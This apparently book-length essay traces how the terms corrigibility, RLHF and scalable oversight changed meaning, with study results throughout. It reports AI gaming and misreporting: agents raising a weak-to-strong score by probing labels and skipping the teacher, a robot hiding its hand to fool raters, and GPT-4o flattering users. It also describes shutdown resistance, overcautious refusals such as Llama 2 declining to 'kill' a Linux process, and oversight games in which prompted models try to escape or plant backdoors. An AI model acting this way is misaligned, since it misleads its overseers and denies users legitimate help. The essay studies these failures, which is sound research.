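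Potham and Harms also stopped using the word when instructing models. Language models associate "corrigibility" with ethical reasoning and balancing the interests of several parties, the opposite of what Potham and Harms want, so their training text calls the property "anapartistic". The old name could have changed the result of an experiment because the model under study had been trained on the literature.

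Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants its models to have, is more moderate. Under it, Claude should not undermine legitimate human oversight, for example through deception, sabotage or resisting shutdown, but may object openly and decline tasks it finds seriously wrong. A model that turned down the pamphlet would behave as Anthropic wants but fail Potham and Harms's proposed test. It could still be corrigible in the sense used in Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, which defines corrigibility as an AI's tendency to let humans change its values.

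### Drift and division

It was useful to separate the shutdown problem from the larger problem of corrigibility. Thornley named this part and listed its conditions, so readers need not mistake a solution to it for full corrigibility. Thorstad did the same with the "catastrophic shutdown problem", and experimenters mostly write about "shutdown resistance", which is what they measure.

Christiano drifted from the original meaning of corrigibility when he redefined it, and so did Potham and Harms when they dropped the fifth requirement. They all said openly what they were doing and had reasons to think the original target was the wrong one. It would be more worrying if people began to call a model corrigible because it stops 99% of the time in tests, since that would replace having no incentive to resist with having a low rate of refusal. Dividing the property into parts also leaves some of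 them untested. The stop-request tests don't check whether a model would repair a broken off switch or report it, which the 2015 paper required.

The name "corrigibility" led Holtman and Turner to argue about whether it fit a proof before they had gone far into the proof. But research on safe shutdown continued after Holtman stopped using the term, which suggests that it affected how others received the work more than what Holtman studied.

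## RLHF, named for a training technique

In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without showing it a backflip or defining one. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 choices, made in less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again.

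Unlike corrigibility, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) worked, at least on small tasks, before it had a settled name. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) called their paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, while DeepMind used "feedback" in its announcement. People regularly used both versions in the early days, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Both names describe the procedure, as McDermott would have wanted, but not its purpose.

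### What its inventors wanted

Christiano and colleagues had in mind tasks where people can recognize a good result but can't specify one. One of their examples was a robot scrambling an egg, where a programmer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings. A rough definition leads to the problem Russell described, and they presented their method as a step towards solving it.

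OpenAI and DeepMind both introduced the method as safety research. In *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI described it as a way to "remove the need for humans to write goal functions" and invited interested readers to join its safety team. In *Learning through human feedback* (2017), Leike, Martic and Legg of DeepMind presented the first results of a collaboration on technical AI safety. Journalists also presented the work as safety research, as in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017).

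Other researchers had already trained agents on human ratings, but newer systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, more than people could rate. Christiano and colleagues trained a second network to predict the rater's choices, so people had to look at less than 1% of what the agent did. They estimated that training an agent on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in human labour.

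"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also checked its method against something other than a rater's opinion. Atari games keep score, and the standard robotics tasks have a formula for success. The researchers hid these scores from the agent and used them to grade it. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robotics tasks. They did less well on the games. With 5,500 comparisons from people, the agent beat the ordinary method at Enduro, a driving game, but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of Qbert are confusing. The hidden score also revealed a problem in some Pong runs where all the feedback came at the beginning. The agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so the rallies went on indefinitely.

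### From a rater's choice to a reward

RLHF for language models has three steps, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. First, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt, and the team used the rankings to train the reward model, the network that predicts raters' choices. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the language model on the reward model's scores.

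A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and the reward model learns from every pair. If x is the prompt, y_w the answer the rater preferred and y_l the one the rater rejected, the loss that training tries to reduce is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap between two rewards into a probability. The 2017 paper used the same model of choice, which dates from 1952. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

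Suppose a user asks what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin. Answer A is that the pumpkin bursts. Answer B is a paragraph explaining that the outcome depends on too many factors to predict. The reward model gives A 0.4 and B 1.2, so it predicts that a rater will choose B with probability σ(0.8), or 0.69. If the rater chooses B, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37, and training pushes the two rewards slightly further apart. If the rater chooses A, the loss is −log 0.31 = 1.17, and training pushes the rewards closer together, more than twice as hard.

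In the last step, the algorithm does not simply maximise r. It maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the model from the first step would have given it. If training has made answer B 20 times likelier, the logarithm is about 3. With β set to 0.1, the penalty is 0.3 and B is worth 0.9 instead of 1.2. If B becomes 1,000 times likelier, it is worth only 0.51. The penalty is there because the reward model has learned from answers much like the original model's, and its numbers for very different text may mean little.

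### InstructGPT and the preference rate

Before this kind of training, language models were awkward to use because they continued a text instead of answering it. Lambert gave a large model without this training the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then went on to write about an Arizona senator, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders. A fully trained model answered in two sentences.

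InstructGPT was a big improvement on GPT-3 by the standard Ouyang and colleagues chose, which was how often raters preferred its answers. Raters preferred them to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Training the largest version by reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. When OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, it said it had used the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

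Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, but their "main metric" was how often raters preferred its answers. They were open about how they arrived at it. Honesty depends on whether a model's answers match its beliefs, which they couldn't inspect, so they measured whether its statements were true. They asked raters whether answers were potentially harmful, then dropped the question because it took too much guesswork about how people would use the text. They kept some narrower tests of truthfulness, toxicity and bias.

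This was goalpost drift, and it removed the hidden score that Christiano and colleagues had as a check in 2017. A bedtime story has no such score, so raters' preferences served as both the training signal and the main test. Ouyang and colleagues also recruited raters who had produced none of the training data, and found that they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the raters who had. The model therefore hadn't just learned the tastes of a few individuals, but it could still have learned mistakes that most raters make.

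Some of the other InstructGPT results already showed that raters' preferences could differ from quality. In a test of toxic language, the model trained only on demonstrations was the least toxic, but raters liked it least, possibly because its answers were very short or broken. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3, and when asked for toxic text, it produced much more toxic output than GPT-3 did.

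The name also doesn't specify which humans give the feedback. InstructGPT's feedback came from about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to these people's stated preferences, not to human values in general.

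As Maslow's argument predicts, training models on comparisons led the field to measure success by comparisons too. Researchers had no obvious alternative, though, and the rate at which people preferred a model's outputs did track something customers cared about.

### What the preference rate misses

The reward model predicts raters' preferences imperfectly, and a strong enough search will find its errors. This leads to over-optimisation, in which a language model's reward keeps rising after its answers have stopped improving. In a 2022 experiment that Lambert describes, researchers at Anthropic split a set of comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used one to train a language model and the other only to grade it. At first both rewards rose, but after about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first no longer carried over to the second. The experiment probably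 understates the problem, because it would not reveal a weakness that both reward models share.

A larger penalty, bigger models and averaging over several reward models all help reduce over-optimisation, but Lambert considers it "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF because a learned reward can never fully match what people want. In lecture slides for the book, Lambert calls a reward model's accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since the model incompletely captures comparisons that are themselves an incomplete record of people's preferences.

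Flattery is harder to fix, because raters may really prefer it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that agreed with almost anything. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, it replied, "That's incredibly powerful." OpenAI withdrew the update on 28 April. Lambert notes in *Lecture 9* that the training run had looked good by the company's own measures. OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

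It isn't clear how much of this training was RLHF in the strict sense. OpenAI's signals included ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which record a user's reaction to one answer rather than a paid rater's choice between two. According to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, OpenAI's later account mentioned reward signals from "a variety of sources" but didn't detail the other techniques. Still, flattery is the failure to expect from any training that rewards immediate approval. The incident also shows that in 2025 a leading company could still release a model with this fault after checking it, though it doesn't show how common the fault is.

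Errors that raters can't see were a problem from the start. In 2017, OpenAI tried to teach a simulated robot to grasp an object. The robot instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object, and the raters approved. The team solved this by adding thick white lines to the picture so that raters could judge depth.

Raters found that InstructGPT invented information in 21% of its answers on tasks such as summarising, against 41% for GPT-3. They could spot these inventions by checking the source text. Errors that take outside expertise to find, such as those in a legal opinion, are harder to catch, and OpenAI generally told raters to skip questions they weren't qualified to judge. Lambert points out that even when raters are competent, the answer they prefer is often only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong.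 Research on supervising tasks that people cannot judge tries to address these limits.

People sometimes blamed RLHF for choices made by the companies using it. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, meaning to stop a program, because it would not harm "any other living being". People said such models had had "too much RLHF". Lambert disagrees, because the refusals also reflected the companies' guidelines for collecting data and the instructions they gave the finished models. Similarly, in the cannonball example, InstructGPT answered that nobody could predict what would happen to the pumpkin, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected the cause was their own instruction to reward answers that admit uncertainty. RLHF pushes a model towards whatever raters reward, and since the name doesn't specify what that is, it is easy to mistake one company's choices for properties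 of the method.

### Removing the human, the reinforcement learning and the preferences

Each part of the name has since turned out to be optional, starting with "human". Human comparisons are expensive, and Lambert puts the budget for a serious project at $100,000 to $1 million. Once models were as good as GPT-4, they could compare answers cheaply and fairly consistently. UltraFeedback, a set of AI-made comparisons, was arguably still the best available for open projects a year after the first successful models trained on it.

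People still often use the name RLHF when a model, rather than a person, compares the answers. Lambert lists Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles, among the uses of RLHF. Lambert reports that AI comparisons do about as well as human ones in academic tests, but the leading companies still use human raters and treat their human data as a "competitive moat". They don't publish the mix of human and AI comparisons, so an outsider who reads that a company used RLHF can't tell how many came from people.

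Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, removed the reinforcement learning in May 2023. The mathematics behind it shows that the best model under the penalised objective above implies a reward for every answer. Up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, this reward is β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). Putting that in place of r in the reward model's loss gives

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x))).

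The constant cancels because both answers have the same prompt. Developers can then train the language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Nobody produced an impressive model this way for months, mainly because people were adjusting the parameters in steps that were too large. DPO then dominated open projects through 2024.

People differ on whether DPO counts as RLHF. DPO has its own name, and technical writers usually group it with RLHF under "preference fine-tuning". But Lambert says that in ordinary use "RLHF" has become "synonymous with multiple overlapping approaches", and he gives DPO and its relatives a chapter in the core of his book. The case for including them is that they solve the same mathematical problem as RLHF from the same data.

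The third change removed the preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a program checks the model's answer, and a correct answer earns the reward. The program might compare a number with the known solution or run code against tests. Lambert and colleagues coined the term in autumn 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous with its model R1. Flattery doesn't increase the reward, though a model may still find a way to pass the tests without doing the task.

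The name "RLHF" was not extended to cover RLVR. Lambert treats RLVR and preference training as separate stages, the first for tasks with checkable answers and the second mostly for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. The broader label is now "post-training", which Lambert's preface to *The RLHF Book*, the edition published by Manning, calls the "term of art for related methods". It refers to when the training happens, after a model has learned to predict text, and does not specify an aim or a technique. By July 2026, Lambert was describing a book still titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as a comprehensive introduction to post-training.

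The name "RLHF" didn't hold researchers to the technique. They replaced its parts within a few years whenever something cheaper or more effective came along, so the orthodoxy that Maslow feared did not form. The name still had a specific meaning, because people who changed the procedure substantially gave their versions new names, and specialists kept the distinctions. The looser use of "RLHF" for all of post-training seems to come from the technique's fame in early 2023, when it was the one part of post-training that most people had heard of.

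### Whether it counted as alignment

Ouyang and colleagues called RLHF an "alignment technique" and concluded that the cost of "increasing model alignment" was modest. They acknowledged that they were not directly facing problems that arise only with superhuman systems, and described their models as neither fully aligned nor fully safe. In a footnote, they noted that companies commonly train models on human data before releasing them, but do so to get good performance on their own uses, whereas the OpenAI team wanted to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. By this account, alignment research differs from product development in its purpose, even when the technique is the same.

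Many later users dropped that distinction. In 2023, people often said that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment", meaning that training a model to imitate good answers made RLHF unnecessary. Lambert quotes the paper *LIMA*, which proposed that alignment largely means teaching a model which style and format to use with people. A model can answer in a pleasant format and still fail Soares and Fallenstein's definition, which concerns the goals a system pursues.

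Christiano, who had led the 2017 work, defended RLHF in a 2023 thread on the Alignment Forum. He argued, roughly, that by getting a simple technique to work, researchers learn how it fails, and that more ambitious ways of supervising AI need the same components. Ouyang and colleagues had already made the second point. Christiano also thought that someone would have developed RLHF anyway.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF had mainly helped companies sell language models. He saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had drawn about $10 billion into AI development. Christiano thought that training on good example conversations would have worked about as well. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because few people had noticed how good the underlying models already were.

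They disagreed less about the money than they had thought. Habryka was counting all investment in AI and put it at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was probably happy to accept that increase for ChatGPT, and estimated that its release had brought human-level AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. They did not settle how much of the effect was due to RLHF.

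Habryka later offered Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a test case. It insulted and threatened users in early 2023, and Habryka considered it commercially unviable. If Microsoft had trained it to imitate example conversations without using RLHF, then imitation was a poor substitute for RLHF. But that account of its training was an outsider's guess. Another participant made a more general point in Habryka's favour, that two models can score almost the same on ordinary tests and behave very differently when people try to provoke them.

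I think Habryka was right that RLHF mattered commercially, and InstructGPT's preference rates were a fairly clear sign of it beforehand. That doesn't show that RLHF was bad for safety, and Christiano's own doubts are better evidence on that question. Christiano thought the best argument against the work's value was that most of the planned follow-up had not worked well on models of GPT-3's size, so researchers could have waited. Christiano had expected methods such as debate to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than they actually needed. So for some years the useful product existed without most of the safety research that was supposed to build on it.

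The technique's limits also bear on whether it should stand for alignment. Some could be fixed with more money. OpenAI, for example, had only one contractor judge most comparisons to keep costs down. Other limits would remain whatever the budget. People want incompatible things, so no training can align a system with everyone's preferences at once, as Ouyang and colleagues conceded. Hiring more raters also does not help if none of them can tell a correct answer from a convincing one. RLHF can contribute to alignment despite these limits, but applying it is not enough to make a model aligned.

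### What companies paid for

Many companies hesitated to invest heavily in RLHF even after OpenAI credited it for ChatGPT, which suggests that the name did not attract the money. Lambert describes a period in 2023 when companies doubted that they needed it and open projects imitated ChatGPT using small sets of example answers. By the end of that year, a competitive model needed some kind of preference training. Lambert judges that the companies that had adopted RLHF early, including Anthropic, "ended up winning out".

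The companies also did not always use the human feedback in RLHF's name. They used AI raters where these were cheaper, and kept human raters where they seemed to give an advantage. Ouyang and colleagues had anticipated that practical concerns would affect which techniques were used. They worried that a safety technique might not be adopted if it had a high "alignment tax", meaning a loss of ability on other tasks. InstructGPT had such a loss at first, and they reduced it by mixing the original text-prediction training back in. They considered the low tax good for safety, and it was equally good for the business.

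The name had some influence on attention. Lambert calls RLHF a "technical and storytelling tool", and for a while the story brought it most of the interest in post-training. The compute used for reinforcement learning then grew, but most of the growth went to RLVR and related methods, whose names include neither "human" nor "feedback". DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU-hours for R1's reinforcement learning, around 5% of what it had used for the underlying model. By late 2025, a single experiment on how to scale such training could take up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

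## Scalable oversight, named for a condition on supervision

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced scalable oversight as one of five safety problems ready for experiments. Its example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away candy wrappers but put a stray phone aside for its owner. The robot could learn the difference by asking people whether they have lost anything, but nobody wants to be asked every time it picks something up. The abstract calls the problem "scalable supervision", so the name hadn't quite settled even within the paper.

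Today the name usually refers to the problem of supervising work that people can't judge, which RLHF leaves open, but in 2016 it referred to an easier problem.

### From costly feedback to feedback nobody can give

Amodei and colleagues described a designer who has a way to evaluate the true objective but can use it only rarely. For the robot, the true objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Training needs far more judgements than anyone could make that way, so the designer uses signals that are easier to check, such as visible dirt. A robot that learns only from visible dirt may sweep the mess under the rug.

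"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested studying this as a learning problem in which the agent sees its reward on only a small share of its attempts, while researchers grade it on all of them. The baseline agent ignores attempts whose reward it can't see, and it learns very slowly. Success means learning almost as fast as if the agent saw its reward on every attempt. For a first experiment, the paper proposed simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible on a random 10% of attempts. It noted that a good solution would probably help reinforcement learning in general, regardless of its effect on safety.

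By this standard the field made quick progress. Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, led the first RLHF paper a year later, and its reward model extended a small amount of human judgement in this way. The 2016 paper had already listed training such a model as a possible approach. RLHF is an answer to the question Amodei and colleagues asked, though an incomplete one, because over-optimisation is the kind of bad extrapolation from limited samples that they had warned about.

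Six years later, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defined the problem as "supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". Amodei and Olah co-wrote this paper too. It cites the 2016 paper when describing the goal as supervision that remains reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance, although the 2016 paper had defined the problem by the cost of supervision.

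Both words in the name changed meaning between 2016 and 2022. In 2016 "oversight" was a scarce resource, and making it "scalable" meant stretching it over more decisions. By 2022 it was an ability that people might lack, and scaling it meant extending it to more capable systems. Under the later definition, someone who looks carefully enough could still reach the wrong verdict, a possibility the earlier definition left out.

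Suppose an AI system writes a million changes to a company's software and the engineers have time to review 1,000. In the 2016 sense, the problem is how to learn enough from those 1,000 reviews to make the other 999,000 changes nearly as good as if the engineers had reviewed everything. In the 2022 sense, the problem is also that the reviews themselves can be wrong. If some of the 1,000 changes contain security holes too subtle for the engineers to see, the engineers will approve them, and a reward model trained on those approvals will favour similar holes in the rest.

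Solving the first problem therefore helps with the second only by making a few good judgements go further, which would be useful because good supervision of a very capable system will probably be slow and expensive. It doesn't correct judgements that are wrong. Solving the second problem wouldn't solve the first either, because if a reliable check takes a week, somebody still has to decide what to do about the unchecked changes.

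The name "scalable oversight" came to refer to a harder problem once people had a working method for the easier one, whereas McDermott's argument implies that the meaning of an aim name will shrink. The risk is similar, because readers can mistake progress on the cost of feedback for progress on supervising superhuman systems. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour under a single heading.

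### Sandwiching

The 2022 definition creates a problem for experimenters, because if nobody can tell whether a system's work is right, nobody can tell whether the supervision succeeded. Bowman and colleagues avoided this problem with "sandwiching", a design that Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who judge the result at the end.

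Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model's training data includes more medical research than any clinician has read, along with many outdated studies and nonsense from social media. Cotra asked whether people with no medical training could get the model to give only sound advice, without consulting a doctor or a textbook.

A full research programme of this kind has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced that it works, and then experts grade it. In the outer loop, researchers revise the technique and start again. The goal is a technique that non-experts can use correctly on the first attempt, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models, because no experts will be available to grade the work of a superhuman system. This demanding criterion comes from the problem, as Maslow thought it should.

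Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler experiment. Participants could talk to the model, a chatbot with 52 billion parameters, but couldn't retrain it. An answer key replaced the experts. One group of five people answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering high-school to professional subjects. Another five answered questions about short stories of around 5,000 words from the QuALITY dataset, with five minutes per question. Each group answered 100 questions with the chatbot and 100 without it.

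| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, from earlier estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model closed about two-fifths of the gap between the model and the experts. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic. They also found it useful to ask about each answer option in a separate conversation, because inconsistencies between the model's answers helped them spot its mistakes.

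Bowman and colleagues called this kind of chat a "trivial baseline" and gave six reasons not to rely on it for more capable systems. For example, participants saw the correct answer after each question, but supervisors of a superhuman system could not. The researchers also dropped the best performer from each group because both had beaten the model without help. This ensured that the model was more capable than the remaining participants, as sandwiching requires, but it made the experiment less likely to include people whom the model failed to help.

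The results for confidence are more worrying than those for accuracy. On MMLU, the chatbot raised participants' average confidence from 54% to 80%, but their accuracy only from 57% to 75%, so slightly underconfident people became overconfident. The group's pooled answers with the maximum confidence of 99% were right 81% of the time. The technique was meant to give people justified confidence, and by that measure it did poorly.

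How the model helps also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) gave an AI assistant to people fact-checking AI-written text. The assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence.

### Weak models in place of people

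Experiments with people are slow. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisors with a small model. They worked at OpenAI, whose Superalignment team studied how to align superhuman systems. Their set-up has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers to a task. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels. This is the student.
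3. Train the same large model on correct answers instead. This is the strong ceiling, a measure of the best the large model can do.

The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

Suppose the task is to mark answers to science questions as right or wrong. The supervisor is correct 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%. A student that copies the supervisor, including its errors, also gets 60%, for a PGR of 0. A student that gets 75% has recovered 15 of the 30 points, for a PGR of 0.5, and one that gets 84% has a PGR of 0.8. A student can outperform its supervisor because it learned a lot about the task in its original training, and the labels only have to indicate which part of that knowledge to use.

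Burns and colleagues tried this with models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the median was about 25%. Adding a term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels, raised that median to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing. Students trained as reward models on ChatGPT's preference data usually recovered about 10%. Reward modeling is part of RLHF, and Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

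PGR can rise without any improvement in supervision if the ceiling model is worse. In the example above, suppose the researchers train the ceiling model carelessly, so that it gets only 80%. The student with 75% now scores 15/20, or 0.75, without having improved. Burns and colleagues guarded against one form of this by giving the ceiling models the same extra round of training that they gave their students.

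Now suppose the large model gets 87% if someone simply asks it the questions. A method that throws away the supervisor's labels would then score 0.9. This can happen because the model has read what people wrote online about similar questions. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage. A superhuman model may know things that no person has written down, which could make its knowledge much harder to draw out.

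The supervisor's mistakes may also be unrealistic. Large models seem to have trouble copying a small model's errors, and larger students agreed with them less. Human errors may be much easier to copy, because models learn from human text and are very good at predicting what a person would say. The same training method could therefore score 0.9 with a small model as supervisor but close to 0 with human supervisors, if the student learned to say whatever those people believed.

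Burns and colleagues acknowledged the problems of leakage and imitation, and called for experiments closer to the real problem. They also distinguished their work, which aimed to improve what a model learns from poor supervision, from scalable oversight, which aims to improve the supervision itself. Other researchers still came to use the set-up as a test for scalable oversight. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same three steps and the same score, and by 2026 Anthropic was calling the weak model and its student a "proxy for scalable oversight".

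### Nine agents and a number to raise

A computer can calculate PGR without human judgment, so AI agents can work on raising it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this job to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor model had half a billion parameters and the student model had four billion. Both had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results on a forum, and they reached 0.97 in five days. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

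Part of the gain carried over to other tasks. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, the latter about double the human baseline. A second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected that they had poorly elicited the larger model's own preferences, which the method needs as a starting point. The summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the trial is weak evidence about the method that reached 0.97.

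The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, and skipped the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some changed a single prediction and resubmitted the set, and the change in score revealed the correct label. The researchers hadn't predicted any of this, and they disqualified the entries they caught. Some of the shortcuts also worked on the harder questions reserved for testing, so a separate test set from the same subject didn't expose them.

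A PGR of 0.97 is a large improvement, but it comes from one dataset and two small models. The production trial is better evidence about supervising frontier models, and so far it shows no gain. Anthropic said it deliberately chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because the problem had a single objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems aren't like this. Wen and colleagues concluded that the hard part of such research is now designing the tests. Maslow's worry about fitting problems to techniques applies to an aim-named agenda here, since researchers can also be drawn to a problem because it is easy to measure.

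### Guards and Houdinis

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly supervision gets harder as the gap in ability widens. They had language models play games in which a Guard tries to catch or stop a Houdini. From the results, they gave each model two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, one for each role. If G is the Guard's rating and H is the Houdini's, the Guard wins with probability

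p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time, and with a rating 400 points lower it wins one time in eleven.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat among models too weak to play it, rise steadily with general ability, and level off once models play perfectly. A simple counting game produced this pattern. In the four oversight games, the relationship between skill and general ability was mostly a straight line over the range they tested.

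They used the lines to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each work 80% of the time all succeed only 51% of the time. For each game, they calculated the number of steps that gives the best overall chance of supervising a model 400 general points above the first Guard.

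| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As villagers, find the secret killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

The estimate for Debate is hardly better than chance, even though it makes Debate look by far the safest of the games. A judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

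How performance changed with model capability is more informative. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models made better Guards but not better Houdinis, which is what a supervisor would hope for. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more from capability than Guards did. Stronger Houdinis did better there only because more of their altered programs worked, not because they were stealthier.

The percentages in the table are rough because they depend on the fitted lines continuing without levelling off. The Houdinis also misbehaved only because their prompts told them to. Engels and colleagues hope that such curves will eventually help estimate the probability of losing control of a powerful AI, but that would require far more realistic games.

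"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" defines scalable oversight as "the process by which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones", which leaves out people. Its introduction also lists "Scalable Oversight", citing Bowman and colleagues, among techniques such as weak-to-strong generalisation, so the name of an aim had started to serve as the name of a method as well.

### Why Google DeepMind writes "amplified oversight"

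In a 2024 summary of its work, Google DeepMind's main team working on existential risk from AI used the name "amplified oversight". The team's aim was to supervise any single situation about as well as a person who fully understood why the system had produced its output. It noted that others often call this scalable oversight, but said that its own aim didn't necessarily include "scaling to large numbers of situations, as in monitoring". "Amplified oversight" therefore covers the 2022 problem but not the 2016 one.

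The old name is still in use. The same summary mentions a subteam called "scalable oversight", and Jain and colleagues list both names among their keywords. The team also cautioned that even perfect amplified oversight might not be enough to align a system, because the system could meet situations unlike those in its training and behave in ways its overseers would reject.

Meanwhile, the problem of volume has become more urgent. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They think the amount of AI output could overwhelm human reviewers long before any of it is too difficult for experts. They quote an OpenAI researcher who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

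Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors choose a piece of research and question the people responsible, who would have to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the research would stop until they could. A reward model that imitates the reviewers would help the cleaning robot in the 2016 problem, but it wouldn't help here, because the purpose is for a person to understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues also found no documented case of a leading company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

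### Better oversight or better models

If researchers measure oversight by how many questions someone answers correctly, a more capable model will usually raise the score. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how far this applies to safety research in general in *Safetywashing*, a title that refers to presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety. They combined models' results on a dozen ordinary benchmarks, including mathematics and common-sense reasoning, into one capabilities score, then checked how closely chat models' ranking by this score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

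Ren and colleagues counted a correlation below 40% as low. The ordinary benchmarks averaged 67.5%. Two datasets common in oversight experiments had higher correlations, 77.7% for GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, and 88.8% for QuALITY. Their correlations with the computing power used in training were 77.2% and 91.6%. They concluded that many scalable oversight methods are repackaged ways of getting better answers. They also complained that people increasingly used the term for work on improving mathematics performance.

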